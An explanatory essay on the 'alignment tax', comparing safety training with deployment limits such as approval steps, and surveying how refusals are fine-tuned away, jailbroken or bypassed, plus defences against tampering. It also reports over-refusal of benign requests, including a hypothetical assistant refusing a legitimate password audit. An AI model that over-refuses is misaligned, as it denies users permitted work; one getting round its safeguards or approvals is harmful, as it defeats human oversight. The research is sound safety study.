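# How easily AI safety costs can be undone: safety training compared with limits on deployment

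## Safety costs in training and in deployment

The alignment tax is the extra cost of making an AI system reliably do what people intend. It can take the form of weaker performance, spending, staff time or delay. Part of the cost arises while a developer trains the model, and part arises later, when a company builds a product around the model and withholds some tools from it or has a person approve each action. Either cost gives someone a reason to remove the safety training or restriction that causes it.

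A hypothetical coding assistant illustrates both kinds of safety cost. A software firm (the deployer) pays a developer for access to a language model and builds the assistant on it. One of the firm's programmers, the user, asks for a script that tries common passwords against the firm's own login page, so that she can find weak accounts. The assistant refuses because the request resembles preparation for a break-in. She then asks it to repair a failing test. It finds the fault within a minute and proposes a change to one file, but it can't continue until she clicks "approve", and she has gone to lunch. Both the refusal and the wait delay her work, but the refusal comes from the model's training and the wait from the software around the model.

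### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a large network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, explains that when the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts these weights to improve its performance. Nobody writes the behaviour out as rules; training produces a file of numbers, and anyone who has that file can run the model or train it further. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access. Others publish it for download, and the model then has "open weights".

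Developers first pre-train a network on an enormous amount of data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but is hard to use. Developers then shape the model in post-training, largely through fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. One common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the model for the kind of output people prefer. Safety fine-tuning uses the same methods on dangerous requests, where the preferred output is a refusal.

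The coding assistant's refusal comes from the model's weights, so the firm cannot remove it by deleting a line of code. The firm also does not have the weights, because it only rents access to the model.

### The loop around the model

A language model only turns text into more text, so other software has to act on its output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request, and a single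 turn may include hundreds of tool calls.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats that loop as what makes a system an agent. It distinguishes the harness, which runs the loop, from the scaffold, which supplies tools, memory and access to services. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "scaffolding" for both the tools and the connecting code, and this wider sense is more convenient for discussing what surrounds a model.

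The model in such a system doesn't act on files directly. It outputs requests, which the scaffold executes. A deployer can therefore require a person's approval before the scaffold executes a request, or leave internet access off the list of tools. The deployer can also remove the loop entirely, as in the Scientist AI proposal for a system that explains and predicts without acting.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers several such arrangements. In plan mode, it reads files and proposes changes but does not edit the source. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews actions instead of the user, so most go ahead without her approval. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode. The invented assistant, which waits for a click every time, is therefore stricter than Claude Code's default in those sessions.

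### Where the term comes from

The idea predates the term for it. In Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page that the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates to February 2017, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broad, roughly human-level abilities or better.) One project hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of producing an aligned advanced AI, while the other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky argued that the careful project would ordinarily take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. By this estimate, the careful project would take at least four and a half years if the reckless one took three, and at least twelve if the reckless one took ten.

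His evidence was mostly analogy to space probes that nobody can repair after launch, NASA software that costs a hundred times the usual amount per line, and hospital equipment. These comparisons are strong reason to expect that safety will add costs, but they can't show how much it will add for AI. The 50% is best read as an experienced guess about software projects. One of the delays on his list is unrelated to training. He noted that if every major event in the system has to pass a human monitor, the humans will limit the system's speed.

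Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a talk that Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019, and reports that Christiano attributed the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as any other, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. According to the entry, the actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

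Christiano saw two ways to respond to the tax. Companies and governments can pay it, which may take persuasion, or coordination among groups that would not pay alone. Researchers can also reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. With the coding assistant, the firm pays the tax by keeping the refusals and the approval step and accepting slower work. The developer could reduce the tax by training the model to tell a security audit from a break-in, or the deployer could reduce it by asking for approval only where an action could do damage.

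### Leike's three taxes

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided safety costs into three kinds. A performance tax is any loss of performance relative to an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, in researchers' time, computing power and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to get from a pre-trained model to a sufficiently aligned one, a framing Leike credits to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Kokotajlo (2020) had earlier made a similar division into performance, cost and date in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, but he compared a system with its competitors, whereas Leike compares it with its own unaligned version.

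Leike's figures for the latter two taxes come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human feedback. He made what he called a "pretty rough" guess that developing it cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost. The alignment pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3, but when he wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three by reusing code and data. He did not expect that saving to carry over to much more capable models, because people would struggle to judge their work and the old methods would no longer be enough. These figures come from an early generation of models and are a poor guide to today's budgets, but effort is still counted as part of the tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures the tax by how complex a technique is to implement as well as by lost capability, and recommends its own method partly because it only adds synthetic text to a data mix the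 developer already uses.

The performance tax is the easiest to define exactly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a general test before safety training minus its score afterwards. If the coding model solved 70% of a set of programming problems before and 67% after, the tax is 3 points. *SAVeR²* (2026) makes the same comparison for reasoning tasks but calls the difference a tax only when the score drops.

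Points on a test are hard to turn into money, and Leike proposed a measure that does so. Inference is the running of a finished model, as opposed to its training. If the safer model needs T% more inference compute to climb back to its old performance, then it pays a T% tax. One way of spending extra compute is "best-of-n", in which the system generates n answers and keeps the best. Leike works two cases:

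- The model always needs best-of-2. Every task takes two runs in place of one, so the tax is 100%.
- The model needs best-of-4, but only on 10% of tasks. Leike multiplies 4 by 10% and gets 40%.

The latter sum depends on how the system runs. Over 100 tasks, running 90 once and 10 four times makes 130 runs, which is 30% more than 100. The figure is 40% if the system attempts all 100 tasks once, discards its answers on 10 of them, and then generates four new answers for each of those 10. Both are sensible ways to run a system, but "T% more" should count only the extra runs, as it does in the best-of-2 case, so the answer is 30%.

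The measure can change how serious a loss looks. If the coding model can win back its 3 points only by running everything twice, a drop that seemed trivial on the test doubles the cost of running the model. How much a percentage matters also depends on what it is a percentage of. Leike imagined AI systems doing the alignment work for the next model, at a pre-tax cost of 1% of that model's development cost. A 1,000% tax would raise this to 11%, which a developer might accept. In the market for ordinary AI services, he thought even a 10% tax could be prohibitive.

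The compute measure doesn't suit refusals, because if the model refuses to write the password script every time, drawing more samples doesn't help and T has no finite value. Researchers interested in refusals count them directly. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) put questions about 16 countries to a range of models and found that the instruction-tuned ones refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones. It, too, calls this 11.5-point gap a safety tax. The gap did not track model size, but it grew with each stage of post-training in the two model families where successive stages could be compared. Cultural questions are very different from coding tasks, so the percentages do not transfer to a coding assistant, but the pattern suggests that the size of this tax depends on the developer's training recipe.

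The tax can also be negative. Leike reports that alignment fine-tuning sometimes raises benchmark scores, and that people on average preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 base model. Base models are awkward to use, so training them to follow instructions is worthwhile on commercial grounds alone. But Leike concedes that this comparison leaves out content restrictions and refusals of legitimate requests. A model can be far more useful than its base version most of the time and still be useless to the programmer with the password script. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, concludes from such work that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and should not assume that improving one always reduces the other.

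### Pricing a restriction on the system

Leike compares the safer version with an otherwise similar version that lacks the safety measure. The same method works for the scaffold if one model, with its weights unchanged, is run on the same tasks in two systems, one with the restriction and one without. The architectural safety cost is how much the restriction lowers the success rate and increases human time and delay.

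An invented example shows why the definition needs to include success, human time and delay. Without restrictions, the coding assistant repairs 80 of 100 faults, taking ten minutes for each and no human time. If a programmer has to approve every action, it repairs 84 because she catches a few bad edits, but each repair takes three minutes of her attention and 40 minutes overall, most of it spent waiting for her. The safety cost of approval is therefore minus 4 percentage points of success, plus three minutes of human time and 30 minutes of delay per repair. If the firm removes internet access instead of requiring approval, the assistant might repair only 70 faults, with no human time and no added delay. Which restriction has the lower safety cost depends on how valuable the programmer's time is and how urgent the repairs are.

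Involving a person can realistically raise an agent's success rate. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent attempted crafting tasks in a game and could ask a person for help after a set number of failures. On complex tasks, the fully autonomous baseline had a success rate near zero, and the agent still needed some human time however long it waited before asking. The person supplied knowledge the agent lacked, such as which tool the job required. Someone who only approves or rejects actions would presumably help less.

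Human time and delay can also differ in practice. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports on people who shared web tasks with an agent called CowPilot. On standard tasks the agent worked for 93.1 seconds on average and the person for 23.9, and participants were neutral on whether they had finished faster than they would have alone. These participants were at their screens throughout. If an approval request arrives while the person is at lunch, it takes the same few seconds of attention but delays the task by an hour.

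*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measures more finely how much an agent relies on people. Its agents work under rules about which data may influence which actions, and any action that the system cannot show to comply goes to a person. The paper counts the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most k such interventions. If the coding assistant finishes 30 of 100 tasks with k = 0 and 80 with k = 5, most of its usefulness depends on someone being available to answer. The test assumes that this person always approves, so it counts requests but not the time they take or the mistaken approvals. An agent that plans its actions to need fewer approvals does better under the same rules, so a deployer could reduce this safety cost through better planning, which applies Christiano's second response to the scaffold.

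Systems compared to measure the cost of a restriction must differ only in that restriction, because the harness has large effects of its own. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared coding agents in their native harnesses and in a neutral one. In one pair, the median completed run took 392 seconds in one harness and 596 in the other, and in another pair it took 280 and 420. Neither difference came from an added safety measure. An approval step may also seem to have a low cost only because nobody is reading the requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that evaluators record how long people take to answer and how often they edit or reject a proposal, since an agent whose requests are approved without real review has more autonomy than the policy states.

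Extra computing power, Leike's yardstick for lost performance, does little to shorten the wait for approval while the programmer is at lunch, because it speeds up only the model's part of the work. But the approval step is software that the firm runs and can rewrite, and the programmer may have a setting that turns it off. The refusal is in the model's weights, which only the developer holds unless it has published them. Christiano's two responses were to pay a tax or to reduce it, but people can also avoid it by removing a safety measure, bypassing it, or letting it lapse by leaving it in place but no longer applying it. Which of the assistant's two costs can the developer, the firm and the programmer each escape in one of these ways?

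## What it means to undo a safety cost

People can undo a safety measure by removing it, bypassing it or letting it lapse. Someone who bypasses a measure leaves it intact but uses the model by a route the measure does not cover. A measure lapses when it stays in place but people no longer apply it. All three can happen both to safety training and to restrictions in the scaffold, the software around the model.

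Suppose the coding assistant's developer had published the model's weights. Anyone could then remove the safety training from a copy by fine-tuning it until it stopped refusing to write the password script. A programmer without access to the weights might instead bypass the training with a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse. A bypass leaves the safety training in place for other users.

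A finished model keeps its safety training, but the developer may not repeat that training for later updates, even if its own rules require a new round each time. Skipping a round can matter because ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakens refusals by accident, as *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) found in some versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

The approval step is simpler. The firm removes it by deleting the code that waits for a click. The programmer bypasses it by running the same model in another coding tool without one, and she lets it lapse by clicking "approve" without reading.

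Some products are designed to prevent lapses in the user's attention. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a "Watch Mode" that applies when a web-browsing agent is on a sensitive site, such as a bank's site where the user is logged in. The agent pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. Continued activity is decent evidence that the user is present, but not that she is reading.

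### Access, price and spread

The six examples differ in what they require and in how far their effects travel. These entries describe typical cases:

| What someone does | Access needed | Removal price | Capability lost | Who can notice | How to restore the measure | How far it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes away the refusals | The weights | Skill and computing time | None to some | Everyone if the copy is public, nobody if it is private | Reload the original weights | To anyone who downloads the copy |
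| Uses a jailbreak | A place to type a prompt | Time to find a prompt that works | Almost none to nearly all | A developer that monitors use | Nothing to restore | To anyone who learns the prompt, until the developer blocks it |
| Ships an update without safety training | The developer's training process | None | Little or none | Anyone who tests the update | Run the safety training | To every user of the update |
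| Deletes the approval step | The scaffold's code or settings | Minutes | The person's corrections | The firm | Change it back | One deployment |
| Runs the model in other software | The model and another scaffold | Set-up time | Depends on the new scaffold | Perhaps the developer, rarely the firm | Return to the assistant | One user |
| Approves without reading | The "approve" button | None | The person's corrections | Almost nobody | Start reading again | One user |

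Removing safety training differs from removing an approval step most in how the results spread. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveyed models whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. It counted 3,471 of these altered models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, and 8,164 repackaged versions, about 2.4 for each altered model, in compressed forms that run on ordinary computers. One account's 192 altered models led to roughly 1,800 of the repackaged versions. If Hugging Face takes down an altered model, the copies stay up under other accounts and on other sites. The person who altered the model can reload the unaltered weights in minutes, but that doesn't remove the copies.

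*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models publicly available on Hugging Face, averaging 15,461 downloads each, and reported that the site had flagged only 16.5% of them with a warning. Neither survey could include models that people altered and kept private.

A changed setting normally affects one deployment, but there are exceptions. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with memory switched off and tight limits on the network requests its command line could make, and said it "may revisit" both restrictions. Because OpenAI runs the product, it could lift either restriction for every user with a single decision. It could also reverse that decision for everyone, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

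Capability loss is harder to generalise about. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measured safety costs against a baseline of models with their refusals removed, and it cites observations that removing refusals may in itself lower general ability. Leaving a vendor's scaffold can also reduce performance. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of five models in three scaffolds in which the same model's score varied by up to 28 points. If the programmer moves to a tool with no approval step and it is 28 points worse at repairing faults, she has made a bad trade, but the new tool could just as well be better.

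### What undoing a measure recovers

By the time a developer sells a model, it has already paid its researchers and the people who supplied feedback, and waited for the safety training to finish. Removing that training afterwards can recover only the performance tax, not the development tax or the delay.

Undoing a safety cost may recover very little, because safety training sometimes doesn't reduce performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" causes. It describes an experiment with two safety datasets in which a reasoning model lost more general capability with the dataset that made it safer. But "inevitably" is too strong. *The Alignment Veto* followed one model through successive stages of training and found that it refused more questions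 but answered the rest more accurately. Removing the refusals from a model like that would recover answers to the refused questions and probably nothing else.

An architectural safety cost recurs with every task. Once the firm deletes the approval step, its programmers stop spending hours approving actions, but it can't recover the hours they have already spent or the engineering time that went into building the step. The performance tax also recurs, because a weaker model performs worse every time someone uses it.

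Sunk costs therefore weaken the case for removing safety training from a finished model, but a developer that hasn't yet trained its next model could still avoid all three taxes by skipping safety training. That would avoid delaying the release, and Jan Leike points out in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that each day of delay has a commercial cost if customers would pay for the unaligned model.

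### When defection pays

Defection means dropping a safety measure to gain an advantage while others keep theirs. A party gains by defecting if

V > r + k + p

where V is the value of the performance it recovers, r is the removal price, k is the value of any capability lost in the process, and p is the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing a $200,000 contract counts as $2,000. For an architectural measure, V includes the human time and delay that the party saves.

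All four terms have to cover the same period. The removal price is usually paid once, while the others accumulate monthly, so over m months the condition becomes m(V − k − p) > r. A high removal price delays the net gain from defecting but doesn't prevent it if V − k − p is positive and the party can wait.

Case (a) is hypothetical. A firm spends $100,000 a month on inference for an open-weight model with a 10% performance tax, which Leike defines as the extra computing needed to match the unaligned model. If the $100,000 is the bill before the tax, V is $10,000 a month. If the bill already includes the tax, V is $9,091, because $90,909 plus 10% makes $100,000. V is lower in either case if removing the safety training doesn't restore all of the lost performance.

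Suppose that V is $10,000, removal costs $4,000 once, and the expected penalty is $2,000 a month. If the altered model needs 3% more computing to make up for damage done during removal, k is $3,000. The firm then gains $5,000 a month and recovers the cost of removal within the first month. If the model needs 8% more computing, k is $8,000 and the monthly gain is zero, so even free removal would not make defection worthwhile. A firm that only rents access to a model can't attempt the removal.

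Case (b) is also invented. A programmer answers 200 approval prompts a day at 10 seconds each, and her time costs $60 an hour. The prompts take about 33 minutes a day, which costs about $33, or about $7,300 over 220 working days. She can recover this by changing a setting.

The sum includes only the value of her attention. V is higher if the agent also sits idle while she is at lunch, but it may be lower if she can't do anything useful with spare ten-second intervals. Removal costs almost nothing, so her decision depends on the expected penalty, p, and on k, the bad edits she would have caught. Ignoring k, she gains unless p exceeds $7,300 a year, for example from about a 1% annual chance of a $730,000 accident. If the firm would bear most of that loss, her own p is smaller.

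The firm in case (a) could gain more than the programmer, up to $120,000 a year before costs, and it would take 17 such programmers to exceed that. But the firm has to find someone able to alter a model and must then accept any flaws in the altered version, while the programmer can act alone in under a minute.

The effort of removal, r, can also fall quickly. According to 10a Labs, stripping the refusals from a model required a working knowledge of its internals until late 2025, when a new tool automated the work. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The condition predicts such a rise when r falls, but the tool doesn't explain all of it. It accounted for only about 54% of new models in early 2026, so people using other methods must also have become more productive or more numerous.

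### Jailbreaks and lost capability

A jailbreak gets the user an answer that safety training was meant to prevent, without changing the model's weights. It counts as a bypass and is the clearest case in which k can be larger than everything else in the condition.

Researchers have trouble judging how good a jailbroken answer is, because few people can grade instructions for a bomb and there is usually no unrestricted version of the model to compare with. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama models to refuse biology or mathematics. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs, so that the model's existing safety training would make it refuse.

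They then ran eight attacks across five benchmarks. The jailbreak tax is (B − J)/B, where B is the unrestricted model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. If accuracy falls from 94% to 8%, the tax is 91%. The largest drop was 92%, on mathematics. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, and two attacks that overcame refusals equally often could have very different taxes. Fine-tuning, one of the eight attacks, removes safety training rather than bypassing it, and it largely preserved accuracy.

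Nikolić and colleagues infer from the best attacks that the alignment tax was small at most, since no attack could restore an ability that the model had lost. That conclusion is fair for the models they trained to refuse a single topic, but the evidence is much weaker for the full safety training that developers give commercial models.

If a jailbreak destroys a share j of the value it recovers, then k = jV and the condition becomes (1 − j)V > r + p. At a 92% tax, V must be more than 12.5 times the sum of the removal price and the penalty. Accuracy is only a rough measure of value, though. Answers that are right 8% of the time are nearly worthless to someone who can't check them, but the programmer can run her password script and try again if it fails.

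The performance that models lose when jailbroken appears to be shrinking. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost 7.7%. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% under one automated attack. The earlier study had found no such advantage for larger Llama models. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of attacks, since 19 of the 28 hid the request in a cipher and Haiku often failed to decode it.

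These averages may understate k for an agent. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found larger losses on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on an agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance by 40% on average. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also failed to get past the separate classifiers that screen Anthropic's models, so using them to remove safety limits is harder in practice than the benchmark scores suggest. Still, the paper seems right to advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable, because an attacker can use the best jailbreak rather than an average one.

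### Base models and scaffolds trained into the weights

A developer that publishes a base model has skipped safety training, so it hasn't incurred any of the three taxes and has nothing to remove. This is defection only if its competitors are incurring them. For a user who could have chosen a safety-trained version, picking the base model is a bypass. The removal price is a download, but k is large because raw base models often fail to hold a coherent conversation, as *Who Pays More for Safety?* explains. Surveys can blur the distinction between skipping safety training and removing it. The most downloaded "uncensored" model in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, with 20 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model.

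An approval requirement can come from a model's training or from the architecture around it. In January 2025, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, had a system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany each request) that required a final confirmation before purchases, deletions and messages. The text is reproduced in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025). When OpenAI moved Operator to a version of its o3 model, it also fine-tuned that model on examples of when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse.

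Whoever controls a system prompt can delete a sentence from it in seconds, but a model that learned in training to ask for confirmation would still ask. A trained model is less consistent than code, however. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI calls an underestimate, and in nearly all cases involving payments, permissions or important messages. Training also doesn't stop the user from confirming without reading.

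Developers can also train a model to do work that its scaffold used to do. In *Harness Annealing*, Yang, Chai and Wen (2026) started with a scaffold that kept a record of progress, imposed an order of work and checked draft answers. They trained a model with 9 billion weights on examples that came with less and less of this support. With tools alone, the trained model scored 77.0 and 77.7 on two sets of questions about code, compared with 75.7 and 78.3 for the original model with the full scaffold. The experiment used two models from one family and a single training run for each, so the result may not hold widely.

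*Training with Harnesses* (2026) found that putting a scaffold back could interfere with what a model had learned from it. But in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a model of the same size often could not learn to reproduce what the original model did inside a scaffold, even with more data or longer training.

The scaffolds in these experiments were meant to improve performance, not safety, but a check can do both. Once the model has learned to catch the errors that affect its score, the firm loses less capability by deleting the check, so k falls and defection becomes more attractive. Deleting the check also removes any protection that the score doesn't measure. Human approval is harder to replace through training, because a model can learn when to ask the programmer but cannot supply her answer.

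## How safety training is removed, and attempts to make it last

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply, because safety training changes which requests the model refuses far more than it changes the model's knowledge. That knowledge comes mostly from pre-training, and safety fine-tuning makes a comparatively small change. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 description of such changes as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain, which a little more fine-tuning can revive.

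For example, someone could get the password script from an open-weight coding model just by removing its tendency to refuse, without training it on anything about passwords.

### The first removals

In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the safety training from the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat for under $200 per model. By 2024, doing the same to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 cost far less.

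Also in 2023, Qi and colleagues weakened the refusals of a model whose weights they did not have. They sent ten harmful examples to a commercial fine-tuning service, which trains a private copy of a closed model on a customer's data. A firm that only rents access to a model can therefore sometimes remove its safety training, if the developer sells fine-tuning. The developer can screen the examples and shut down the copy, but *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which harmful training data got past screening.

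Qi and colleagues also gave early evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident.

### Knowledge and willingness

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured what a model knows separately from what it will answer. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that are harmless in themselves but require expertise relevant to dangerous uses. They counted whichever of the four options the model rated most probable as its answer, so a refusal could not hide what it knew. They tested willingness by asking openly dangerous questions and recording how often the model complied.

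They multiplied accuracy by compliance to estimate the model's "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is how much this product increases when someone removes the safeguards.

In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. The gap between models with and without safeguards grew with model size in both Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

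This growth partly follows from how the gap is calculated. If removal raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model, the gap is each model's accuracy multiplied by 0.90. That is 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the small model and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the large one. When removal works equally well at every size, the gap has to grow with knowledge. The more informative finding is that the larger models' safety training was not much harder to remove. The absolute scores are less informative, because a model that guessed among four options would be right 25% of the time and still score 0.24 at 95% compliance.

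Before the safety training was removed, the product stayed below 0.05 for most of the Llama models, whatever their size. A developer that tests only the version it releases would therefore see roughly constant risk from one generation to the next, while the risk from altered copies grew.

Removing safety training by fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. A different method, which edits the weights without any training, caused almost no loss, so someone who wants an unrestricted model can choose that method instead.

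The study covers only two model families with ordinary safety training. It may also overstate the danger, since a model that does well on harmless questions could do worse on dangerous ones.

### Tests on newer models

In 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested nine kinds of tampering on a wider range of models, 21 in all, most with 8 billion weights or fewer. They scored answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that gives 0 to a refusal and up to 1 to a specific and convincing answer. For each model and method, they tried 40 variants and kept the most harmful result, but only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For example, a model that began at 59% had to stay above about 53%.

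All 21 models, including five with added defences against tampering, scored above 0.74 under at least one method. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller trial, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 reached 0.93, so size offered no protection here either.

The limit on lost capability makes these scores more believable. Without it, the search could produce a version of Qwen3-8B that complied with harmful requests but whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%, leaving it little use for any task, including harmful ones.

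Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, but much less than deliberate attacks did. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model, average harmfulness was 0.35 after this fine-tuning and 0.85 after the attacks. The 0.35 comes from the same search for the worst variant, so a typical firm that fine-tunes a model should expect a smaller effect.

The newest models in these tests, the Qwen3 family, date from 2025 and are far from the strongest open models of 2026. There is no obvious reason to expect the newer ones to resist tampering better. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail under tampering and recommends worst-case fine-tuning tests as a necessary step before release. Developers rarely publish such tests. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and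 colleagues (2026) knew of only one frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported them, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### Defences against fine-tuning

A developer can try to make safety training harder to remove. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen such defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later. An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, and each defence is designed to prevent one or the other.

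Anchoring defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences let the model learn it but try to make its general ability collapse in the process. In the condition for profitable defection, anchoring raises the removal price, r, and self-destruction raises the capability lost, k.

The defences also differ in how they represent a future attacker. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does at something. Let L_s be the loss on refusing harmful requests, L_c the loss on ordinary tasks and L_h the loss on producing harmful answers. The defender wants L_s and L_c to be low, and adds them together as L_align. The attacker wants L_h to be low without raising L_c much.

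Zloczower and colleagues reduce all fifteen defences to four templates. The first tries to place the model in a "robust basin", a region of possible weights in which it stays safe:

L(θ) = max L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ), with the maximum taken over every δ in Δ

Here θ is the released weights, δ is a change to the model, Δ is the set of changes the defender considers, and λ sets how much extra importance ordinary ability receives. Under this formula, the defender finds the change in Δ that does the most damage and trains the model to stay safe and useful even then. Vaccine, one defence of this type, disturbs the model's internal activity while it is being trained to refuse. Another, VAA, applies changes to the weights and gives more emphasis to the groups of safety examples that the model currently handles worst.

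The weakness is that the defence covers only weight changes within Δ. For example, a model with a single weight might be released with that weight at 0 and refuse harmful requests as long as it stays between −1 and 1. If each training step moves the weight by 0.001 in the same direction, the model is safe for 1,000 steps, with no guarantee after that. Real fine-tuning moves billions of weights at once, often not in a straight line, so the failure is less sudden.

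The look-ahead template puts a small attack inside the defender's own training:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ)

The defender simulates an attack on the current weights to get the altered weights θ′, and R penalises whatever the defender wants to avoid in the altered model. The penalty can serve either strategy. Booster, an anchoring defence, simulates one harmful training step and penalises the resulting fall in L_h. CTRAP also simulates one step, but it trains the altered model to answer ordinary questions with a fixed error message, so that an attacker ends up with a useless model.

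Suppose that one step of harmful training normally reduces L_h from 5 to 4, and that Booster limits the reduction to 0.1. If every later step were just as weak, the attacker would need ten steps to reach 4. That is a small delay, and the formula does not require later steps to be as weak as the first.

The remaining templates work without a simulated attack:

- **Information removal:** L(θ) = L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ). The minus sign rewards the model for being bad at harmful answers. R_purge pushes its internal activity on harmful requests towards something uninformative. RepNoise, for example, pushes it towards random noise. The numbers α and β set the strength of each part.
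- **Coupling:** L(θ) = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ). The added term ties progress on harmful tasks to losses on ordinary ones. SEAM does this by training the model so that a step which improves harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse. SDD instead trains it to give fluent but irrelevant replies to harmful requests, in the hope that undoing this habit will also damage its ability to follow instructions.

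For each of these protections, the defender trains against a certain range of changes or length of attack, or builds in a certain link between harm and ability, and then publishes the weights. An attacker can then go beyond what the defender considered.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether the defences still work when an attacker keeps fine-tuning the model. They applied six of them to four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr) and ran the same harmful fine-tuning at three strengths, for a total of 72 defended runs. For comparison, they also attacked undefended versions in the same way. They measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points in each run, which made three passes through the training data.

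In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1.

The rise in all 72 cases is less conclusive than it sounds, because most of the defended models started near zero and could hardly fall, and the smallest rise was only 0.022. The comparison with undefended models is better evidence. At the strongest setting on Llama 3.1, the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. In most runs on all four models, harmfulness rose during the first pass, just as it did without a defence.

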